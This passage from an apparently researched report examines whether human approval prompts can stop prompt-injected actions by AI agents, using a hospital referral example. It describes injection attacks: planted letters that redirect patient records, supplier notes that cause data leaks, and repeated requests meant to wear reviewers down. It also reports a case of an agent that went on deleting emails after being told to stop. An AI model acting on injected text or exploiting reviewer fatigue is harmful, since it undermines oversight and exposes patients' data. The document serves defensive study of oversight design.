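No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence, in which an injection corrupts an agent's draft and a clinician with access to the original decides whether to approve it. Clusmann, Lee and Zhang and their colleagues tested models without a clinician checking the output. Biro and colleagues tested doctors, but on errors that no attacker had designed. The physicians in the study by Hauke and colleagues read manipulated answers but couldn't open the source or decide what to do with a patient. Clinicians who could open the letter might catch many of the missing diagnoses, but only if they read it even when the summary gave them no reason to.

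## Under what conditions can human approval stop an injected action?

A reviewer can knowingly stop an injected action only if five conditions hold. A sign of the harm must be visible to the reviewer, who must notice it and be able to interpret it. The reviewer must also have the time and authority to refuse, without unacceptable consequences. Finally, the system must run exactly what the reviewer approved.

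All five conditions must hold for a reviewer to refuse an injected action knowingly rather than at random. If each condition holds for 90% of the injected actions that met the previous ones, the reviewer stops 0.9⁵, or 59%, of all injected actions. Improving one condition can't raise the catch rate above the rate at which the weakest of the others holds, so a more informative approval prompt does little if the reviewer doesn't read it.

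### The conditions in the hospital

In the referral case, the sign of harm is the outside address. If the approval prompt shows only "send the records to the referring practice", the clinician has no reason to refuse, however careful she is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action.

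Even the full details of an action may not be enough for a reviewer to catch an injection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants it to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but sending the file is harmful because of where its contents came from. A similar case in a hospital would be a referral sent to the right practice with psychiatric notes the patient had asked to keep private.

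The clinician must also read the address, and effort alone may not ensure that she does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists self-control as a requirement for effective oversight, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. In the paper's example, supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles fails this requirement if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A clinician who answers a hundred prompts a day between patients may also be unable to keep her attention on them.

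Seeing the address doesn't help the clinician if she can't tell whose it is. She needs what *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls "an independent basis for judgment", which here means a source the attacker couldn't have written, such as the hospital's own directory rather than the telephone number at the foot of the malicious letter. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer needs only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know how to avert it, so one directory entry may be enough for the clinician.

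The reviewer can refuse in practice only if the agent waits for her answer, because she can't recall an email once it has gone. She also needs the authority to hold up a referral that a senior colleague requested. She will be reluctant to refuse if she would then have to prepare the whole referral by hand. A button that sends the records to the address in the directory would make refusing easier.

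Some controls only appear to give people a choice. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. Yan cites a real case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Finally, the software must send exactly the records she approved to exactly the address she approved, or her decision controls nothing.

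Sterz and colleagues give a similar list of requirements for an overseer: causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The five conditions assume the reviewer has fitting intentions, so they are necessary but not sufficient. A reviewer who doesn't care about the harm may approve the action even when all five hold.

The EU's AI Act also covers human oversight. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to let overseers detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The only requirement about attention is that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. The experiments on instructions and training described earlier give little reason to think that awareness is enough.

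### What happens when injected actions are rare

Suppose reviewers answer *N* prompts a year and a share *p* of them, the prevalence, are for injected actions. The reviewers' catch rate is *c*, and they refuse a share *f* of the legitimate actions (the false-denial rate). Two formulas then describe the year:

- Harmful approvals = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)
- Share of denials that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

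Suppose reviewers see 25,000 approval prompts a year, about 100 per working day, and one in 1,000 is for an injected action. Both the volume and the prevalence are assumptions. The reviewers would then see 25 injected actions a year, or roughly one every two weeks. If they caught 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 22 of the 25 would go ahead.

Much better reviewers might catch 75.8% of injected actions and refuse 14.2% of legitimate ones, the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured with the best of four approval screens. Only about 6 injected actions would go ahead. But the reviewers would also refuse about 3,540 legitimate actions, and only 0.5% of their denials would be correct. If each mistaken refusal took ten minutes to sort out, this would take the hospital 590 hours a year. Reviewing the actions would take about 230 more, at the study's median of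 33 seconds a decision.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 1999. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the same arithmetic to software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a computer system. He assumed that two in every 100,000 log records came from an intrusion. For two-thirds of alarms to be genuine, software that detected every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one record in 100,000. He believed that a security officer who saw too many false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

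Reviewers could learn a similar lesson from their own refusals. If more than 99% of these turn out to be mistakes, a reasonable person will start refusing less often, and will then miss more injected actions. At a 75.8% catch rate, at least half of refusals would be correct only if reviewers refused no more than about one legitimate action in 1,300. They refuse 14.2% of legitimate actions, or about one in seven.

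### Adding a filter before the reviewer

A hypothetical filter now checks every proposed action before a person does. It sends reviewers 1% of the legitimate actions and 90% of the injected ones, and lets the rest run. Reviewers then receive about 250 legitimate requests and 22.5 injected ones a year, so they answer 272 prompts instead of 25,000, and one in 12 is for an injected action.

The table shows the results with and without the filter. It includes the rates from Yan's study as a check, although that study tested an overeager agent rather than an injected one. The testers' rows are incomplete because Anthropic hasn't published their false-denial rate.

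| Reviewers' rates | Filter | Injected actions that run (of 25) | Legitimate actions refused | Denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 13.6% (Anthropic) | No | 21.6 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Catch 13.6% (Anthropic) | Yes | 21.9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Catch 59.6%, falsely deny 5.9% (Yan) | No | 10.1 | 1,470 | 1.0% |
| Catch 59.6%, falsely deny 5.9% (Yan) | Yes | 11.6 | 15 | 48% |
| Catch 75.8%, falsely deny 14.2% (Hossain and colleagues) | No | 6.0 | 3,540 | 0.5% |
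| Catch 75.8%, falsely deny 14.2% (Hossain and colleagues) | Yes | 7.9 | 35 | 33% |

At the highest catch rate, people stop about 17 of the injected actions the filter sends them and approve 5.4. Another 2.5 get past the filter and run unreviewed, so about 8 go ahead, compared with 6 when people review everything. In return, mistaken refusals fall by 99%, about a third of denials are correct, and reviewing takes two and a half hours a year.

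If the filter blocked everything it flagged, only the 2.5 injected actions it missed would run, but the 250 legitimate actions it flagged would be blocked too. Reviewers approve about 214 of those legitimate actions, along with 5.4 injected ones. Their review therefore mainly protects the hospital's work from the filter's mistakes, and it makes security slightly worse. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of injected actions, the filter achieves almost nothing, because they approve nearly everything it flags.

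All these figures assume that reviewers keep the same rates when injected actions are rare, which is probably false. Half of the proposals in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, and the researchers warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

In the suspicion-score model described earlier, the study's rates correspond to a difference of about 1.8 between the average scores of legitimate and harmful actions. If a reviewer with that ability set the threshold that minimises mistakes, they would catch about 0.1% of injected actions at a prevalence of one in 1,000, and about 32% at one in 12. Nearly all 25 injected actions would then go ahead without the filter, and about 18 with it. This is a pessimistic case, since it treats a leaked record as no worse than a delayed referral. But it suggests that the table understates the filter's value, because the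 filter raises the prevalence, which leads reviewers to catch a larger share of the injected actions they see.

The table also assumes that the filter and the reviewers make mistakes independently. In Anthropic's experiment, however, testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to catch.

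That matters less here, because people see only what the filter flags. The bigger concern is that they will refuse legitimate actions. The 1% of legitimate actions that the filter flags are likely to look unusual, so people may refuse far more than 14.2% of them. If they refused half, they would refuse 125 legitimate actions a year instead of 35, and only 12% of their refusals would be correct. The filter's 90% could also fall, since an attacker can look for actions that it tends to allow.

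### Why repeated requests need a limit

The calculation so far covers only one approval request per injected action. But an agent that still has the planted text in its context may ask again after a refusal, perhaps in different words. If each decision were independent, a reviewer who catches 75.8% of injected actions would refuse two requests in a row 57.5% of the time and five in a row 25% of the time. The attacker would therefore have a 75% chance of getting at least one of five requests approved, even against the best of the three groups of reviewers in the table.

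Real decisions about repeated requests aren't independent. A clinician who has recognised an attack will probably refuse it every time, which makes 25% too low. But if she refused only because she was unsure, she may take a second request as confirmation that the task needs this step, and by the fifth she may approve it just to stop the prompts.

Attackers already use this tactic against login approvals. Many organisations have staff confirm each login by tapping a notification on their phone. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger hundreds of these notifications in a short time, according to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Some users press "accept" by accident or to make the notifications stop. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies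 accepted a simple request on the first try. If each notification had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, an attacker who sent a hundred would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Limiting repeat requests also leaves legitimate actions blocked when reviewers refuse them by mistake. With a false-denial rate of 14.2%, letting the agent ask twice would cut the share of legitimate actions that stay blocked to about 2%, but raise the share of injected actions that go ahead from 24% to 42.5%. It would be better to let only the user reopen a refused request. The clinician could then correct her mistake, while planted text couldn't trigger another request. The software would have to recognise a reworded request as the same one, for instance by comparing the records and the address rather than the description.

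A refusal can also be evidence of an attack. The Western Australian Government's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023) passes on CISA's advice to investigate login requests that users deny. In the hospital, someone could check the letter that led to a refused request before the agent opens another letter from the same sender.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This stops the agent from trying indefinitely to get past the classifier, but it leaves the next decision to a person who, according to Anthropic's figures, is much more likely than the classifier to approve a dangerous command.

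### A case in which review worked

In a test at Microsoft, human reviewers removed every planted instruction that reached them. Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *VerificAgent*, studied agents that operate Word, PowerPoint and Excel and keep written notes on what they learn. A harmful rule in those notes could affect every later task. The researchers gave an agent 60 chat instructions, each meant to plant such a rule, for example never to ask permission before deleting old file versions.

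Each instruction had to pass through two automated steps before it could enter the agent's permanent notes. One summarised what had happened in the task, keeping only the relevant changes, and the other removed phrases that would alter the agent's behaviour. Thirteen of the 60 instructions got through both steps. Human reviewers then found and removed all 13 in what the paper calls a "routine oversight pass".

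The paper doesn't describe the reviewers in this test or say how many there were. Elsewhere it refers to experts who check the notes with software that highlights doubtful phrases. In a separate exercise, experienced annotators using this software took about seven minutes to check 50 entries, or 8.4 seconds each, compared with an hour using a spreadsheet. The researchers report no deadline or competing task, and they don't say whether the reviewers of the planted rules knew an attack was under way. They also don't report how many harmless entries the reviewers removed, so the false-denial rate is unknown.

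The sample of 13 planted rules is also small. Reviewers who missed one rule in five would still remove all 13 about 5% of the time. The paper's main experiment can't narrow down the miss rate, because it treats the reviewed notes as error-free by definition.

Still, the task met the five conditions unusually well. The harm was visible in the text of the rule, and many of the 60 rules were blatant, such as one telling the agent to trust external links and downloads from any source. The reviewers' task at that moment was to check the notes, so the check did not interrupt other work. They needed only general knowledge of office software to recognise the danger. They could remove a rule by deleting a line, and no patient or colleague was waiting for the result. The researchers then froze the approved notes, so the agent used the version that people had checked.

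The clinician has few of these advantages. A request to send records to an unfamiliar address is much less obviously wrong than a rule to trust every download, and she must judge it while the referral is pending.

The test also gave the attacker only one instruction at a time. Nguyen, Desai and colleagues argue that an attacker with several turns would just repeat the same attempt, leaving the basic problem unchanged. But if each attempt had the same 22% chance of surviving the automated steps, five independent attempts would get at least one rule through to the reviewers about 70% of the time.

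More entries would also give reviewers more work. Nguyen, Desai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in regular use could produce thousands of new notes a day. At 8.4 seconds each, 3,000 notes would take one person seven hours to review.

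## What should an approval screen show?

An approval screen should show what the user forbade, exactly what the agent is about to do, and what that action would accomplish given the agent's earlier steps. These facts should come from a record that the agent can't write to. In the most direct test of such a screen, people who used it approved fewer than half as many harmful actions as people who saw a plain prompt. Designers can also slow reviewers down or make them interact with an important detail. This keeps people reading, but it takes longer and can lead them to refuse harmless requests.

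### Why a permitted action can complete a forbidden task

In the invoice example, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had allowed only summary totals, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is acceptable by itself completes something the user prohibited. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the proposed action, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

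Showing the full address can reveal a local violation, such as sending records to a stranger. It doesn't help when a referral goes to the right practice but includes private psychiatric notes, because the clinician then needs to know what the attachment contains.

A complete log of the agent's steps would contain this information, but the reviewer would have to find the few entries that matter and work out how they connect. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that finds and connects those entries for her. It follows four principles.

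The screen should start with the user's restriction, word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It should list the exact tool, file and recipient next to the agent's history. These details should come from software that records the agent's calls, not from the agent's description of them. If the details change after the review, the software should check them again.

A single statement directly above the buttons combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. This isn't labelled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare these facts with the restriction. Each claim links to the recorded events that support it, and the screen marks any gap in the evidence.

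To write the statement, the monitoring software tracks the data's provenance, or where it came from. Each file the agent creates inherits the origins of all its inputs, even those the agent used only in part. A file that really contains only totals therefore still has the raw invoice rows among its origins, so the software also has to record how the agent made each file.

For the referral with psychiatric notes, such a screen could quote the patient's request for privacy and state that the attachment includes two letters from the psychiatric clinic. The clinician could then open the letters before deciding.

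### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of four screens to 20 of them. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, which gave 960 decisions. Half of the requests were malicious.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
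|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with a linked statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People with the fuller screens also refused more legitimate requests, so they may just have become stricter. The suspicion-score model used earlier allows a rough check. If people with the plain prompt had refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, as people with the linked statement did, they would have blocked about 57% of harmful requests instead of 45%. People with the linked statement blocked 75.8%, so about 60% of the improvement came from telling harmful and legitimate requests apart more accurately.

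Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more facts. The log and the linked statement contained the same facts, but people approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the linked statement. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). The linked statement probably helps, but this study is too small to be sure. With the linked statement, people decided about five seconds faster, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.

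The linked statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too short to explain data that passed through several files, and suggest adding a diagram or a step-by-step account.

At the study's median times, a reviewer answering 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them with the linked statement and 27 with the plain prompt. Volunteers also rated the log and the linked statement as much more demanding than the plain prompt, at 43 to 44 on a workload scale compared with 27.

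The study can't show whether the linked statement would keep its advantage after months of mostly legitimate requests, because half of the requests in the study were malicious and each session lasted about 20 minutes.

The statements the volunteers read were also always correct. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring software raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations in that test, but only 51 when its record of the agent's activity was incomplete. If the software misses the crucial connection, the reviewer sees a well-organised screen that omits the problem. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent, and they propose testing people with deliberately faulty summaries.

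A screen could also label requests that originate in outside text, for instance "Prompted by an instruction in the referral letter". None of the four tested screens had such a label. With it, the clinician could see that the action wasn't her idea, which she can't see from the address alone. But genuine letters also contain requests, such as to book an appointment or send back results, and if the label appeared on most of the agent's proposals, she would soon stop noticing it. It would be more informative if it appeared only when outside text had led the agent beyond the task she gave it, though software would have to recognise when that had happened.

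### A clearer display can make people surer without making them more accurate

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Microsoft researchers (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) improved the display of an agent's work and found that people became more confident when they were wrong. Each of their three studies had 12 technology workers and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps as it goes.

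In the first study, people supervised the agent with its existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained two.

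The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Checking whether the process seems reasonable is a poor test for prompt injection, since an attacker can choose an action that fits the process.

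For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record of the agent's work and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) to 37 (77.1%).

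The paper's averages imply that the two extra correct judgements were good answers participants no longer rejected, and that they still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, the true effect on confidence could be anything from almost nothing to very large.

The source of the checklist's information may explain why it didn't help people find errors. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' ledger uses an independent record. But one study asked people to judge answers and the other asked them to approve actions, so comparing the two can't settle how much the source matters. Still, a designer has little reason to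 display a tick when the only evidence that a requirement is met is the agent's own report.

Participants in the first study also disliked being able only to accept or reject an action. Four of the 12 wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. The button suggested earlier, which sends the records to the address in the hospital's directory, would offer one.

### Changing the prompt and forcing attention to a detail

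Changing a prompt's appearance slows habituation but doesn't prevent it. In two experiments, one with brain scans and one that tracked mouse movements, Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated much less to warnings that kept changing. The three-week experiment with students' phones, described earlier, used 16 versions of the permission request, half of them animated. Refusals of forbidden permissions still declined, but only about a third as much as when the request never changed.

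Changing how an approval screen looks each time adds little work for the reviewer, but it has possible drawbacks. A clinician may take longer to find the recipient's address if it moves around. People who are used to prompts that look different every time might find it harder to recognise a fake one.

A more forceful method is to make people interact with the detail that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) had online workers answer the same dialog repeatedly, then changed one line to tell them to choose "no". With a plain dialog, 14% did so the first time the line changed. Printing the line in yellow on black, as standards for warning signs recommend, raised this only to 15%. But 58% chose "no" when they had to sweep the mouse across the line before continuing, and 73% when they had to retype it.

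The evidence on how well this effect lasts is mixed. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by the same group, varied the number of repetitions. As repetitions increased, the share of people who responded to the change fell by about two-thirds with a plain dialog but didn't fall with the two designs that made people interact with the line.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated the test of the mouse sweep in *Replication* (2019), and found that 55% of people responded after one earlier dialog but only 37% after 20. The sweep still worked better than a plain dialog, for which the rate fell from 28% to 15%. In a second experiment with 1,236 people, the share of unsafe choices with a plain dialog was 16 percentage points higher after 20 earlier dialogs than after one. With the sweep, it was about one point higher. All of these tests of repetition lasted minutes, whereas reviewers may use the same approval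 screen for years.

In their second experiment, Busse and colleagues also offered some people a bonus of up to 50 cents, which they lost if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. The bonus cut unsafe choices by 12 to 14 points. Most approval prompts have no such immediate penalty, because the harm from an injected action may appear much later or fall on someone else.

Forcing attention slows people down, especially at first. In the repeat of the original test, people with the mouse sweep took a median of 32 seconds on an early dialog, compared with 9 seconds for a plain one. After 20 dialogs, the times had fallen to 4.7 and 2.0 seconds. Retyping stayed slow even with practice.

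Making people retype a request can also deter them from approving harmless ones. In another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, a game requested access to people's computers. When the request was to read every file, 51% of people who saw a plain dialog agreed, compared with 7% of those who had to retype the request. When the request was only to store a website cookie, retyping also reduced agreement, from 57% to 23%. The retyping groups had only about 30 people each, but some of the apparent caution was probably reluctance to type. In a hospital, the same reluctance would delay genuine referrals.

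Both methods depend on the designer choosing the right detail. Retyping the address would help the clinician notice that the records were going to a stranger. It would not help in the invoice example, where the auditor's address was correct, and it could distract the reviewer from the attachment. An attacker who knows which detail people must retype can also make that detail look normal.

People may also notice a suspicious detail and continue anyway. In an early trial of a software installation dialog, some people recognised that "Miicr0s0ft" was misspelt but installed the program because they trusted their antivirus software to protect them. A similar cause may explain why the warnings about compromised agents, described earlier, reassured some participants.

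### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a suitable replacement for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three times out of four.

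Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other groups had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, these three groups followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The three groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the others.

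People without AI did better still on the same questions, choosing correctly 49% of the time, so forcing people to think undid only part of the damage from wrong advice. When the researchers counted the replacement as well as the ingredient, the fall in following bad advice could have been due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that making your own choice first works better than waiting.

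Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs that reduced overreliance most also received the worst ratings from participants. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%. Among other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. An employer can't assume that every reviewer will respond like the first group.

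Forcing people to think has also failed in decisions about psychiatric patients. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three designs meant to force thought didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of patients' risk of violence. It also describes five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This supports linking each claim on an approval screen to its evidence, because a clinician is more likely to check an attachment she can open with one click.

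Questions about an AI system's plan may be more useful than a general pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Adding the exercise about a changed step brought no further benefit. Participants thought that exercise was the more helpful of the two, although it was less effective, so user preference is an unreliable guide to which questions to include on an approval screen.

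Reviewing a plan resembles approving an agent's actions, but no attacker had influenced these plans. A question about assumptions might lead the clinician to ask what evidence the agent has that an address belongs to the referring practice. If the agent bases its answer on the malicious letter, the answer won't help her.

Reviewers can also state their judgement before the agent starts work, but this may not help if the statement is vague. In Yan's study of a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who decided on each action as it came up. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made its request. Of the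 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133.

The clinician could make a more specific commitment by selecting the referring practice from the hospital's directory before the agent opens the letter. If the agent later proposed a different address, the screen could show it beside the directory address, which nothing in the letter could change. None of these experiments tested a commitment that specific.

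## How many approvals should people be asked for, and when?

Agents should probably ask people to approve only a few actions, each just before a step that can't be undone. The research doesn't establish an ideal number. In most hospitals that ranked or removed alerts, clinicians responded to a larger share of those that remained, but the increase was often small. Fewer requests don't guarantee more careful review. In one experiment with a simulated agent, people who wrote rules to reduce the number of requests let more unwanted actions through than people who approved everything one by one.

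### What hospitals learned from ranking and removing alerts

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. The first displayed alerts differently according to severity and didn't let clinicians continue past the most severe. The second didn't distinguish alerts by severity. Over a year, clinicians accepted 29% of 31,876 alerts at the first hospital and 10% of 39,474 at the second.

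Clinicians at the hospital that ranked its alerts accepted all of the most severe ones, but only because the software gave them no choice. The moderately severe alerts are a better test. Clinicians accepted 29% of those at the hospital with ranking and 10% at the hospital without it. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the study counted accepted alerts rather than injuries. Even without ranking, clinicians accepted 34% of the most severe alerts, over three times the rate for moderate ones, so they must have been reading at least some of the alerts.

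Labelling an alert as severe may achieve little when clinicians disagree with the rule behind it. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, these alerts were already uncommon, at fewer than one per 100 prescriptions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* shows that 44% of them came from a single rule about combining certain blood thinners, and prescribers overrode 92.4% of that rule's alerts. Refining the rule might have helped more than changing how the alerts looked.

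Some hospitals have removed whole classes of alert. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore turned off its intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians withdrew rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. But because fewer orders triggered alerts, the number withdrawn fell from about 3,280 to 2,910.

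For orders that triggered only one alert, the study also shows how clinicians responded to each type:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The hospital had hoped that showing fewer interaction alerts would make clinicians pay more attention to other types of alert, but it didn't. Clinicians did accept a larger share of the remaining interaction alerts, though this may not reflect greater attention either. If they had always accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have raised the average acceptance rate without any change in behaviour. The hospital's earlier records didn't separate severe from intermediate alerts,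 and the study didn't measure harm to patients.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence on safety. The trial tested software that warned doctors only about drug combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients. After adjusting for differences between patients and units, patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care, and that doctors monitored them better when a risky combination was unavoidable. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from adding useful alerts rather than removing useless ones.

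An agent's actions could be ranked in a similar way. In the referral case, the agent could read letters and draft appointments without asking, but would need approval to send anything outside the hospital. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that developers should explicitly decide what oversight to require for each of payments, deletions, password handling, permission changes and outside messages, since they don't all need the same.

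Attackers can exploit a ranking of actions more easily than a ranking of drug interactions. A letter's claims don't change how two drugs interact, but an attacker can look for a harmful action with a low rank, such as inviting an outside guest to a calendar entry that contains a patient's details.

### Approving a plan instead of each action

Another way to reduce requests is to have people approve the agent's whole plan once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't show that reviewing plans is better at stopping attacks.

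A developer can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as an unsuitable method or a missed requirement. Rejecting it also takes little effort, since the work hasn't started and the agent can write another plan. If the original plan contained a harmful step, the next version may contain it too. To compare plan review with command review properly, researchers would need to plant harmful steps in plans and measure how often people catch them, as Anthropic did with individual commands.

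In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that used plans, but those strategies didn't improve people's success at intervening as much once a problematic action was visible.

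A plan can clear up a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, which would explain the fall in problematic actions. But injected actions have a different cause, and a plan doesn't necessarily help people recognise trouble later. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment required their judgement, and not only on which controls they had.

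Injected text usually reaches the agent after the user has approved the plan. The clinician might approve "read the referral letters, open each record and prepare an appointment" before the agent opens any of the letters. The plan is harmless, and she can't see the instruction that will later change what the agent does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* explains that agents that operate a computer through its screen currently choose each action based on what they see. Her approval therefore doesn't stop the agent from departing from the plan.

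The paper proposes a planner that writes the complete plan before the agent sees any untrusted content, with branches for the situations it expects. If software holds the agent to that plan, injected text can't add a step, but it might still change a detail within one. For example, if the approved plan is to send records to the address in the letter, an attacker can put their own address in the letter.

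Approving a plan may also give people a reason to check less afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Many worked hard on drafting plans with their agents, and several later treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One developer reviewed the plan and said of the work that followed, "I don't care what it does in between."

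Developers rarely watched their agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, but an injected action that adds one email to a task wouldn't make the run unusually long.

These interviews suggest that plan approval leaves a gap in oversight between the start of the work and the final review, which is when the agent reads outside material. Software could partly close this gap by comparing each action with the approved plan and asking the user about any departure. The interviews didn't involve a test attack, and they can't show how often an agent's departure from its plan went unnoticed.

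### Rules that people write in advance

Standing rules can also reduce requests, but they offer little protection if people avoid making firm decisions. Yan compared three permission designs with 113 participants in a study that included the simulated day described earlier, in which seven of the agent's 18 actions overreached.

One group reviewed every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four broad categories of action.

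| | Approve every action (34 people) | AI model screens actions (44 people) | User-written rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

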